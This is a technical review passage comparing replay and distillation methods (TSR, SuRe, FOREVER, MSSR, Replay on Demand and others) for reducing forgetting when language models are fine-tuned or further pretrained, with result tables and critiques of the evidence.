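In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose Transfer-Selective Replay (TSR), which saves a copy of the LoRA weights at the end of each task. When TSR replays examples from an old task, it adds a KL loss that keeps the model's predictions close to those of that task's copy. For new examples, it uses the copy from the most similar old task. The timing resembles that of function distance regularisation, which records outputs at the end of each task.

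TSR chooses which old tasks to replay based on how much they should help the new one. Before training, it measures each task's average gradient at the same starting weights, then replays more data from old tasks whose gradients point in a similar direction to the new task's. Mixing in data from an unsuitable task raised the loss on some new tasks.

In the main experiments, Qwen2.5 models learned eight tasks in turn, with 50 examples per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the classification tasks in one sequence, measured just after the model learned each task and again at the end. ER used a tenth of its training for replay.

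| Method | 0.5B model, just after | 0.5B model, at the end | 7B model, just after | 7B model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39.8 | 26.4 | 66.0 | 58.4 |
| DER++ | 26.2 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 26.4 |
| ER | 43.5 | 40.6 | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| TSR | 43.9 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 |

DER++ did worse than training with no protection. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it lost only 2.4 points after learning, but its accuracy just after learning was already 37 points lower than without protection, so the problem was plasticity rather than stability. The squared logit distance may have been summed over the vocabulary instead of averaged, which could have made the logit loss too large for the model to learn anything new. In the factorial study, which used an averaged loss and 5,000 examples per task, DER++ learned the new tasks as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. The poor result here may therefore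 be due more to the loss weights or the small tasks than to logit matching itself.

TSR was the only method whose accuracy on old tasks rose during later training in all the main experiments. It also had higher final accuracy than ER when half of ER's training was replay. But TSR both selects what to replay and distils, so its lead does not measure the effect of distillation alone. At 7 billion parameters, choosing the best old task no longer improved learning on this sequence, and TSR's advantage came mostly from better retention.

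Meng and colleagues also varied the teacher, the old copy of the model that supplies the target outputs, but the choice made little difference. Attempts to make distillation improve learning on new tasks harmed both learning and retention. They conclude that the teacher mainly limits how far the model moves, rather than supplying knowledge about a particular task. In image classification, however, the stored scores' information about similar classes added about 4 points. Only the teacher's drift consistently mattered in long sequences of tasks, since the most recent copy leans towards the latest task. That fits the poor results of distilling from the previous model in multilingual BERT.

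### Model size, sequence length and the timing of logits

The experiments cover a narrow range of conditions.

| Study | Largest model | Training stages | Source of the target outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M'hamdi and colleagues | Multilingual BERT | 6 languages | The model from the previous language |
| Alssum and colleagues | 7B | 1 task after safety training | The safety-trained model |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 9B | 3 tasks | The original model |
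| Zhang and colleagues | 8B | 15 tasks | The original model |
| Meng and colleagues (TSR) | 7B | 8 tasks | The model at the end of an old task |

The largest model in these tests has 9 billion parameters, and its test was limited. GeRe uses the longest sequence, with 15 tasks, but tests neither DER's squared logit distance nor a version that matches outputs without labels. For DER itself, the longest sequence on which labels and logits were tested separately has three tasks. A fixed teacher might hinder learning more over a longer sequence, because the model would have to learn more and more while staying close to its original outputs.

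The experiments that preserve safety or general ability take their targets from a finished model before the new training begins, whereas the original DER records them during training. Targets from before training cannot protect a skill that the model learns later in the sequence. To protect code completion learned in the first task, for example, DER would have to store code examples during that task, with logits from a model that had only partly learned it. None of these studies isolates the effect of when the logits are recorded, or tests whether logits from the first pass over a small fine-tuning set would pull the model back towards its behaviour before the task.

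The safety results also depend on fixed lists of requests and automated judges. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test attacks that adapt to the model's defences, such as optimised suffixes or conversations over several turns. Both safety studies measure refusals and performance on the new tasks but not general knowledge, so a buffer of 500 safety examples could preserve the model's refusals while other abilities decline unnoticed.

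## Experiments on replaying stored examples in fine-tuning

Most studies of replay in language models store examples with their correct answers, but not the logits that dark experience replay adds. Early results suggested that a small amount of replay can prevent much of the forgetting. In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and co-authors trained BERT on five text classification datasets in turn and found that replaying 100 stored examples for every 10,000 new ones greatly reduced forgetting. In 2022, Scialom and co-authors taught eight new tasks to T0, a model that could already follow instructions. Replaying about 1 percent of the data from earlier tasks preserved most of its earlier performance.

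### The usual task sequences

A typical experiment trains a model on several datasets in turn and then tests it on all of them. Four sequences are common.

| Sequence | Tasks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Four text classification datasets: news, product reviews, encyclopedia entries, web questions | A class name |
| 15-task benchmark | The same four, plus more sentiment analysis, logical inference, paraphrase detection, word meanings and question answering | A class name or a short choice |
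| SuperNI | Three tasks each in dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarisation and sentiment | Mostly short texts |
| TRACE | Eight tasks, including stance detection, finance, meeting summaries, code, science questions and arithmetic | Class names, numbers, texts and code |

The 15-task benchmark is a poor test of how well a model retains new knowledge. Meng and colleagues found that ten times more training data raised a small instruction-tuned model's accuracy on the benchmark's tasks by only 2 points on average, so the model had little left to learn.

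Forgetting on this benchmark also looks unusual. A T5 model trained without protection against forgetting ends at 4.2 percent accuracy, far below what guessing would score, because several tasks have only two permitted answers. The model must often be giving answers that don't belong to the task, such as labels from a later dataset. Replaying a few examples per task may be enough to restore the right set of answers, which would help explain why small buffers do so well here.

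### How much replay fine-tuning needs

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, varied the amount of replay for Llama-3.1-8B with its weights stored at 16, 8 or 4 bits. They trained the model on eight language-understanding datasets together, then on grade-school mathematics, then on programming. In each later stage, they mixed in a random 0 to 20 percent of every earlier dataset. Replaying 0.1 percent raised language-understanding accuracy after the mathematics stage from 45 to 65 percent. They recommend replaying 1 to 2 percent for language understanding and 5 to 10 percent for mathematics and code, rising to 20 percent at some precisions.

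These percentages are shares of the old datasets, which differ in size. The language datasets together have about 170,000 training examples, and the mathematics dataset has about 7,500. The recommended amounts are therefore 1,700 to 3,400 language examples and about 370 to 750 mathematics examples. When the model is learning mathematics, the number of replayed language examples is about a quarter to a half of the number of new mathematics examples, far more than 1 to 2 percent.

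The recommendation for code can only reflect how well the model learned code while replaying other tasks. Code was the last task, so the experiment could not show how much replay prevents the model from forgetting it. The study also had no repeated runs and is inconsistent about whether compressed models need more or less replay, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

Other experiments compare replay with methods that store no examples. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) used T5-Large, and *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-0.6B. Both trained with LoRA and stored 2 percent of the data. O-LoRA, one of the methods compared, gives each task its own low-rank addition and penalises overlap with those of earlier tasks. The table gives final scores in percent.

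| Method | T5, 4 tasks | T5, 15 tasks | Qwen3, 15 tasks | Qwen3, SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 39.3 | 4.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 47.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Plain replay | 76.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Plain replay beats EWC in every column, usually by a wide margin. Its lead over O-LoRA with T5 is much less certain. On 15 tasks the lead is only 0.3 points, and O-LoRA was ahead in two of the three task orders. Hazard and colleagues also copied the EWC and O-LoRA figures from another paper. The Qwen3 experiments are better evidence because Feng and colleagues ran all the methods in the same framework. In those experiments, replay led O-LoRA by 11 points on both sequences.

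### Choosing surprising examples

Before training on a new dataset, SuRe computes the model's average next-token loss on each example and stores the examples with the highest loss. Each task gets an equal share of the buffer. Hazard and colleagues argue that high-loss examples are easy to forget and produce large gradients, so a few of them can represent much of the old task's effect on the weights.

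Selecting examples by surprise may be unreliable, because a high loss can also come from a wrong label or garbled text. Two earlier comparisons, one in reinforcement learning and one on language tasks, found that it did worse than reservoir sampling. SuRe's accuracy also depends on how it measures surprise. When it used the loss on the answer alone, accuracy on the 15 tasks fell from 72.1 to 61.2 percent, probably because the buffer filled up with a few surprising classes.

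SuRe scores 3 points higher than reservoir sampling on the 15 tasks, but reservoir sampling doesn't give tasks equal shares of the buffer, and it stores examples while their own task is still in progress. A fairer baseline gives each task the same quota and fills it with random examples when the task ends. The table compares all three methods, with scores in percent averaged over three runs of each of three task orders.

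| Stored examples | Replayed per new example | Reservoir | Random, equal quotas | Surprising, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1/2 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| 300 | 1/4 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 300 | 1/8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| 300 | 1/16 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 68.4 |
| 150 | 1/4 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| 500 | 1/4 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| 1,500 | 1/4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

In the first row, equal quotas and later storage account for 2.4 points of the improvement, while selecting surprising examples accounts for only 0.9. Selecting surprising examples helps more when replay is rare. In a small test on plain text from five academic fields, surprising and random examples worked equally well.

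Hazard and colleagues also average the weights over time. They train one set of LoRA weights normally and keep a second, slower set for use at test time:

$$\theta_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{slow}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{fast}}.$$

Averaging with $\beta = 0.995$ raised accuracy on the 15 tasks from 69.1 to 72.5 percent with reservoir sampling and from 72.1 to 75.1 percent with SuRe. It helped at least as much as switching from reservoir sampling to SuRe did. It fails if $\beta$ is too high. One pass over 15 tasks of 1,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes only about 235 steps. At $\beta = 0.999$, the slow weights move only about a fifth of the way towards the fast ones in that time, and accuracy falls below 60 percent.

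Ordinary training settings can matter more than either change. With settings from another paper, SuRe's accuracy without averaging rose from 72.1 to 77.3 percent. The study lists 76.3 percent for joint training, so that figure evidently isn't an upper limit for all training settings.

### Choosing when to replay

FOREVER changes the timing of replay. Feng and colleagues found that when Qwen3-0.6B learned a new task, its loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step during the first 60 steps but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. They therefore replay often at the start of a task and less often later, following the review intervals of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days that people use for memorisation.

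To convert days into training time, FOREVER adds up the size of the weight updates since the task began:

$$\tau_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\rVert.$$

The total change in the weights over the first 24 steps counts as one day. If that total is 1.2, the model trains on the buffer when $\tau$ reaches 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 8.4 and 18, making two passes each time. A penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, more strongly when recent updates have been large.

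FOREVER scored 69.4 percent on the 15 tasks, compared with 65.1 for plain replay, and 42.1 on SuperNI, compared with 34.6. Those gains combine the schedule with the penalty. Feng and colleagues separated them on one SuperNI task order. Removing the penalty lowered the score from 42.5 to 39.9. Keeping it and changing only the schedule, with the same amount of replay, gave these results:

| Replay times, in "days" | Final score |
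|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 41.5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 |
| Long intervals first, then short ones | 37.2 |

The schedule added 1.6 points over even spacing, less than the penalty added. Measuring time by weight updates instead of steps added 1.2 points, though the two measures gave similar schedules. The day 7 replay came between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task, compared with step 168 in a schedule based on steps.

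Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, choose both the timing and the examples. Their method keeps an estimated memory strength $m$ for each stored example, which decays over time:

$$m \leftarrow m\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a+b\,\tilde\ell}{S}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is the example's rescaled loss, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $S$ is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets $m$ to 1 and normally raises $S$, so $m$ then decays more slowly. The method favours examples with low $m$. Suppose two examples have the same loss and start at $m=1$, but one decays at a rate of 0.2 per step and the other, with twice the stability, at 0.1. After five steps, their values of $m$ are 0.37 and 0.61. If the chance of replay is proportional to $1/m$, the first is about 1.6 times as likely to be replayed. The intervals between replays also lengthen during training, and the share of replayed data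 shrinks.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, then on grade-school mathematics, then on competition problems. Average scores were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher with MSSR than with replay at fixed intervals. On a sequence of 11 tasks, MSSR's average advantage was 3.3 to 4.4 points across three models. Much of this advantage came from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9 percent with MSSR and 43.2 percent with fixed replay. Training with MSSR took about 5 percent longer. All strategies used the same number of steps, but the proportion of replayed examples changes over time in MSSR, so it may not have replayed as many examples as the fixed schedule.

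### Gains and run-to-run variation

SuRe and FOREVER report averages without spreads, as do MSSR's main comparisons, so these results alone don't show whether the gains exceed chance. For uniform replay on TRACE, Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation in final accuracy of a little over 3 points across five runs, with both a 0.5-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model. If SuRe's runs varied that much, the difference between two averages of nine runs would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. For FOREVER's averages of three runs, it would be between 2.5 and 2.8 points.

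The real variation is probably smaller, because Meng and colleagues used only 50 training examples per task. Even so, no single gain of 1 or 2 points is convincing. SuRe's results are more convincing together, since surprising examples beat random ones with equal quotas in six of the seven settings. FOREVER's advantage over even spacing could easily be chance, but the loss of more than 5 points from putting the long intervals first is harder to explain that way.

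MSSR's gains on 11 tasks are larger, but inconsistent results elsewhere in the paper reduce confidence in them. The paper reports two versions of its comparison of replay intervals. In one, MSSR's intervals reach 89.1 percent accuracy and fixed intervals reach 84.6 percent. In the other, the accuracies are 78.5 and 76.1 percent. Two tables on buffer size also give conflicting figures.

Transfer-Selective Replay (TSR), the method from Meng and colleagues, replays more data from helpful old tasks. When half of all training was replay, TSR's final accuracy exceeded that of uniform replay by 1.0 to 2.8 points in four settings, or 1.1 to 1.8 standard errors. No single result is conclusive, but all four favor TSR. Part of the lead may come from TSR's distillation rather than from its choice of which tasks to replay.

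### Substitute web text and a KL penalty

These methods assume the developer has the old data. Riemer and colleagues tested what can be done without it on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on one of five tasks at a time, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. For replay, they used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in place of Qwen's unpublished training data.

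They combined this with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. Unlike dark experience replay, they compute the penalty on the inputs of the new task and not on the replayed text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(x,y)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x))\big].$$

Here $q$ is the model being trained, $p$ is the original model, and $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer. The replayed web pages add only an ordinary next-token loss. The penalty is therefore closer to Learning without Forgetting, which also trains the model to match the original model's outputs on new inputs.

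The table shows forgetting as the average drop on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The last column shows the gain on the new task, measured by how closely answers resemble the reference answers on a 100-point scale. All figures are averages over seven runs per task.

| Web texts per new example | KL weight $\beta$ | Forgetting, 1.5B | Forgetting, 14B | Forgetting, all sizes | New-task gain, all sizes |
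|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without protection against forgetting severely lowered scores on the general tests. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 68.3 to slightly below 48.1, the smallest model's score before fine-tuning. Larger models forgot more, even as a proportion of their original scores. Riemer and colleagues note that earlier work found the opposite, and that larger models do seem to forget less when the new dataset is large.

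Adding one web text per new example cut average forgetting by about two thirds, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Seven texts worked hardly better than one, so the remaining forgetting may come from what web pages lack, such as instructions followed by good answers, rather than from too little replay. The original data were unavailable, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have worked.

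The KL penalty alone, at a weight of 0.01, reduced forgetting more than web text alone did, but it also removed more than a quarter of the gain on the new task. The reduction in forgetting is surprisingly good for a penalty that never uses old inputs, given how badly Learning without Forgetting did on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the new inputs are ordinary English instructions, so keeping the model's answers to them close to the original answers also preserves much of its general behaviour. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, images of new classes contain much less information about the old classes.

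The combination involves a trade-off between learning the new task and preventing forgetting. With one web text per example, a weight of 0.001 keeps the full gain on the new task but leaves 2.8 points of forgetting, while a weight of 0.01 removes the forgetting but loses about 40 percent of the gain. The reductions in forgetting are probably too large to be due to chance. However, each model learned only one new task, so the results don't show whether the method works over a long sequence of tasks.

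### Long sequences of tasks

Replay falls further behind joint training as sequences get longer. With T5, plain replay trails by 3.1 points over four tasks and 7.2 over 15. With Qwen3-0.6B, the gap over the 15 tasks is 12.7 points, which FOREVER reduces to 8.4. Hazard and colleagues also ran one 15-task order on Llama-3.1-8B, where plain replay reached 50.5 percent, SuRe 68.5 and joint training 69.1. SuRe's 18-point gain over plain replay is far larger than any in the controlled T5 comparisons, but better balance between tasks may explain much of the gain, because this experiment had no baseline that chose examples at random with an equal quota for each task.

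Storing more old examples narrows the gap between replay and joint training but does not close it. On SuperNI, increasing the buffer from 2 to 50 percent of the old data raised FOREVER's score from 42.5 to 46.4, while joint training averaged 48.2.

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the 15-task benchmark and SuperNI together into one sequence of 30 tasks. FOREVER scored 27.9, the best of the four methods tested, but it had averaged about 56 on the two sequences separately. Most of this drop came from learning new tasks less well, a problem that better protection of old tasks would not solve. Final scores were 10.8 points below those measured just after each task, which implies an average of about 38 just after learning, compared with about 59 in the separate sequences. Feng and colleagues don't examine why new tasks were learned less well.

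### Whether replay helps new learning

Old examples might also help a model learn a new task. Meng and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks by training on an equal mix of 50 examples from a new TRACE task and data from one other task. The result depended heavily on the pair. Adding one kind of arithmetic question lowered the loss on another kind by 0.88, while adding science questions raised the loss on arithmetic by 0.26. Tasks with long answers, such as summaries and code, benefited from almost any source, while classification tasks and short questions were more easily harmed.

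Replay helps most when new examples are scarce. With only ten examples of one arithmetic task, replaying the best source raised accuracy by 6.6 points, about as much as adding ten more examples would have. Replaying all sources equally gave less than half that gain. The gain shrank as the number of new examples grew, and on some other tasks replay eventually hurt performance.

The effect was much smaller in full sequences of tasks. The table gives percent accuracy just after the model learned each task, with replay making up half of training. NumGLUE is a sequence of eight kinds of numerical reasoning question.

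| Sequence and model | No replay | Uniform replay | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 0.5B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 43.9 |
| TRACE, 7B | 66.0 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| NumGLUE, 0.5B | 31.6 | 31.4 | 33.0 |
| NumGLUE, 7B | 58.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 |

Uniform replay produced a clear gain only for the small model on TRACE. The other differences are weak evidence at best, because the standard deviations are mostly between 1 and 2 points. The larger model had little to gain on TRACE because it already learned nearly as much from 50 examples as it could from 500.

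## Experiments on replay in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining experiments use far more data than the fine-tuning experiments, often billions of tokens of plain text, and the model usually trains on each new text only once. Plain text has no separate tasks with correct answers, so researchers measure forgetting as a rise in next-token loss on held-out text from the old corpus. A rise of 0.1 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token has fallen by about 10 percent.

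The replay buffer can hold the entire old corpus. At 4 bytes per token, 100 billion tokens take up 400 GB, which costs under $10 a month to store at the price Cho and colleagues quote. Training on the old text again is more expensive than storing it. If replay makes up a share $r$ of every batch, training on the same amount of new text takes $1/(1-r)$ times as much computation as without replay, or 1.33 times for a quarter and twice for a half. If total computation is fixed, more replay means less new text.

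### Raising the learning rate again

Developers usually lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pretraining, and a model that continues training at that value adapts poorly to new data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) therefore raise the rate to near its original peak, then lower it again as they train on the new data. The higher rate can move the weights further, which increases forgetting, so the researchers also replay some of the old corpus.

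Ibrahim and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model on one English corpus, then continued with either a second English corpus, with 5 percent replay, or German text, with 25 percent. Total computation was the same for every replay share. In both cases, final loss and average benchmark scores matched those of a model trained from scratch on both corpora, with a fraction of the computation. A 10-billion-parameter model gave the same result for the English pair. They suggest comparing several replay shares in short trial runs, because the differences appear early in training, and don't recommend one share for all cases.

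### Replay or a larger model

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) asked whether the computation used for replay would help more if it were used to train a larger model. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. In some runs they also used Reptile, the partial weight update that MER uses to align gradients. They applied it only once every 500 batches, so it added almost no computation.

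The table gives the final loss averaged over the three languages.

| Training | 99M | 560M | 1B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.23 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| 25% of each batch replayed | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.08 |
| 50% replayed | 2.65 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| Reptile only | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.37 | 1.33 |
| 25% replayed, with Reptile | 2.80 | 2.35 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| 50% replayed, with Reptile | 2.48 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 0.86 |

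The 1.90 is the average of the three published losses for that model. The paper prints 2.24, which doesn't match them.

More replay lowered the loss at every size, and so did adding Reptile. But a lower final loss doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting. The next table shows the loss on English alone, right after the English stage and again after German.

| Training | 1B, after English | 1B, at the end | 6B, after English | 6B, at the end |
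|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3.00 | 3.70 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 25% replayed | 2.50 | 2.78 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 50% replayed | 2.30 | 2.50 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, replay cut the rise in English loss from 0.70 to 0.28 or 0.20. The 6-billion-parameter model forgot little even without replay, and nearly all of replay's advantage on English was present before French training began. The buffer already held English text during the first stage, so the replay runs presumably gained from extra training on English.

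Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25 percent replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that a larger model is a better use than raising replay from 25 to 50 percent. Adding 25 percent replay takes as much computation per new token as making the model a third larger. It lowers the loss of a 560-million-parameter model to 2.40, below the 2.50 of a model twice the size without replay. The larger model also needs more computation every time someone uses it.

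Raising replay from 25 to 50 percent takes as much extra compute as making the model 1.5 times larger. Rough interpolation between the published losses gives about 2.0 for a 1.65-billion-parameter model with 25 percent replay, slightly better than the 2.08 of the 1-billion-parameter model with 50 percent. Starting from 560 million parameters, the same calculation slightly favours more replay. The case for a larger model therefore depends heavily on the 6-billion-parameter results. Without replay, English loss falls by 1.1 between the two largest models, several times what scaling laws for pretraining usually predict, so I would not put much weight on the exact size at which a larger model becomes the better choice.

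### Predicting how much new text a model can take

Trial runs cost less if a formula can predict their results. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, pretrained models of 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then continued for 20 billion tokens on mixtures of that general text and financial documents. Here $R$ is the share of new text, so the replay share is $1-R$. For a fixed training length, they fit the final loss with

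$$L(R)=\alpha R^{s}+\beta,$$

using separate constants for general and financial text. As $R$ grows, the financial loss falls, while the general loss barely changes at first and then rises. The critical mixture ratio (CMR) is roughly the largest $R$ at which the general loss ends no more than a chosen tolerance above its starting value.

In an invented example, the general loss is 2.50 before continued pretraining and the fitted curve is $2.46+0.5R^2$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the final loss may be at most 2.51, so $R^2\le 0.1$ and $R$ can be at most 0.32. Of 20 billion tokens, about 6.3 billion would be new and 13.7 billion replayed. Raising the tolerance to 0.05 allows $R$ to reach 0.42.

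For financial text, Gu and colleagues estimate a critical ratio of 29.8 percent for the 460-million-parameter model and 34.9 percent for the 940-million-parameter model. For academic papers, which were more common in the original data, the smaller model's ratio is 36.7 percent. These ratios correspond to replay shares of 63 to 70 percent, far above the 5 and 25 percent in the 2024 recipe. The shares are probably higher mainly because Gu and colleagues allow almost no rise in general loss, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compare average performance on old and new data with that of a fully retrained model.

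### When old text improves the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay, which normally impairs new learning, can improve performance on the new data when those data are scarce. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, nearly all general web text. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instructions with answers (Flan).

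The baseline trains on web text first and then on the target data, repeated up to 64 times for a total of about 256 million tokens. The replay runs mix fresh web text into that second stage. When replay makes up half of the second stage, for example, that stage doubles to 512 million tokens and the first shrinks by 256 million, so total computation stays the same.

To express the gain in terms of data, Kotha and Liang trained a reference method on 4 to 64 million target tokens, fitted a curve of loss against data, and used it to convert each method's loss into an equivalent amount of target data. A gain of 1.87 means the baseline would need about 7.5 million target tokens to match the loss that replay achieves with 4 million.

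| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay with one continuous schedule | Continuous schedule, replay and some target data early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The last two columns use a stronger baseline, in which one learning-rate schedule covers both stages and falls sharply at the end. Only someone who controls pretraining can use this baseline. Replay no longer helped when three quarters of the target data appeared in the first stage.

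Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models on two kinds of data that were probably rare in pretraining. Replaying general instructions raised accuracy on a web-navigation test by up to 4.5 points, from 32.9 percent. Replaying English web text while training on 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2 points. These runs added replay to the target data, so they also trained for longer. Riemer and colleagues saw no such gain from web text, perhaps because scarcity matters and their models could already do tasks such as simplifying text.

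One of the two reasons Kotha and Liang suggest for the effect is that the loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. They have not shown that the jump does lasting harm.

The other is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear model of 400 weights. The model first learns the old task, then estimates from a few noisy examples how far the new task's correct weights differ from the old task's. With too few examples, it fits the noise. Old examples show no difference between the tasks, so adding them pulls the estimate towards zero. With $n$ new and $m$ old examples, and more examples than weights, the estimate averages $n/(n+m)$ of the true difference but is much less noisy. Chaudhry and colleagues saw the reverse case, in which new data kept a network from overfitting a tiny buffer.

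Directly penalising the size of the difference worked better than replay in the linear model. Weight decay, the nearest equivalent in the language models, helped little. The linear model therefore explains how replay could help, but not why it works better than ordinary regularisation in language models.

### Adjusting replay during training

Replaying a fixed share of old text treats all of it alike throughout training. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) cap the share of old text at 20 percent but schedule each example separately, using an algorithm designed for human flashcards. The model's loss on an example determines a recall score from 0 to 5. An example that keeps scoring 4 returns at successive intervals of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 training steps. A score below 3 resets the interval to one step. New examples follow the same rule.

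Before training, the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama scored 54.3 percent on questions about old Wikipedia text. After training, it scored 11.7 percent without replay, 25.2 percent with uniform replay, and 49.0 percent with scheduling. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.2 percent with uniform replay and 51.6 percent with scheduling.

The large gain on TinyLlama is doubtful. The questions are multiple choice in the style of MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, so a score of 11.7 percent suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format as well as losing knowledge. The gain also depends on the exact share of old text. With scheduling, old-knowledge accuracy was 49.6 percent at a 20 percent share, but 23.6 percent at a 5 percent share and 23.4 percent at a 35 percent share.

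The broader tests are just as hard to interpret. The Llama model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.6 percent to 38.8 percent without replay and to 6.8 percent with uniform replay, but stayed at 76.7 percent with scheduling. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Atreya and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the larger drop with uniform replay.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the amount of replay change too. At each step, their method draws equal numbers of old and new texts, scores them all, and trains on the highest-scoring half. The scores are

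$$s_{\text{new}}(x)=\ell_\theta(x)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x),\qquad s_{\text{old}}(x)=\ell_\theta(x)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the current model's loss, $\ell_{\theta_0}$ the original model's, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ that of a model already trained on the new data alone. A new text with a current loss of 2.1 and a reference loss of 1.8 scores 0.3. An old text whose loss has risen from 1.1 to 1.5 scores 0.4 and takes priority. An old text whose loss was 2.5 and still is scores zero, however difficult it may be.

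All old texts score zero at the start, so training begins almost entirely on new data. The share of replay grows as the model forgets, reaching 19 to 32 percent of the batch late in training. The table compares the method with fixed replay shares. The task columns give the average drop in accuracy, in points, over four groups of general abilities.

| Training | Legal text, Nemotron 12B: new loss | Rise in old loss | Task drop | German, Qwen3.5 9B: new loss | Rise in old loss | Task drop |
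|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Fixed, 10% (legal) or 17% (German) | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, 20% (legal) or 32% (German) | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

On legal text, loss on old data rose 43 percent less with Replay on Demand than with replay fixed at 10 percent. But Replay on Demand replayed 21 percent on average, and the rise was only 13 percent smaller than with replay fixed at 20 percent. On German, it replayed 16 percent and had slightly lower loss on both old and new text than replay fixed at 17 percent, but lost more accuracy on the tasks. Each condition had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

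The method replays more data from the sources the model would otherwise forget most. When the Nemotron model was trained on German, these sources appeared in training at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data.

The selection method's main practical advantage is that nobody has to choose a replay share in advance, but it takes extra computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, scoring two texts for every one trained on adds about two thirds to the computation for training. The reference model also needs its own training run. Including the main run, the total is nearly as much computation as trying three fixed shares. A smaller model can select the texts instead. Thede and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the sequence of texts chosen for a 4-billion-parameter one, and the results were close to those of 32 percent fixed replay.

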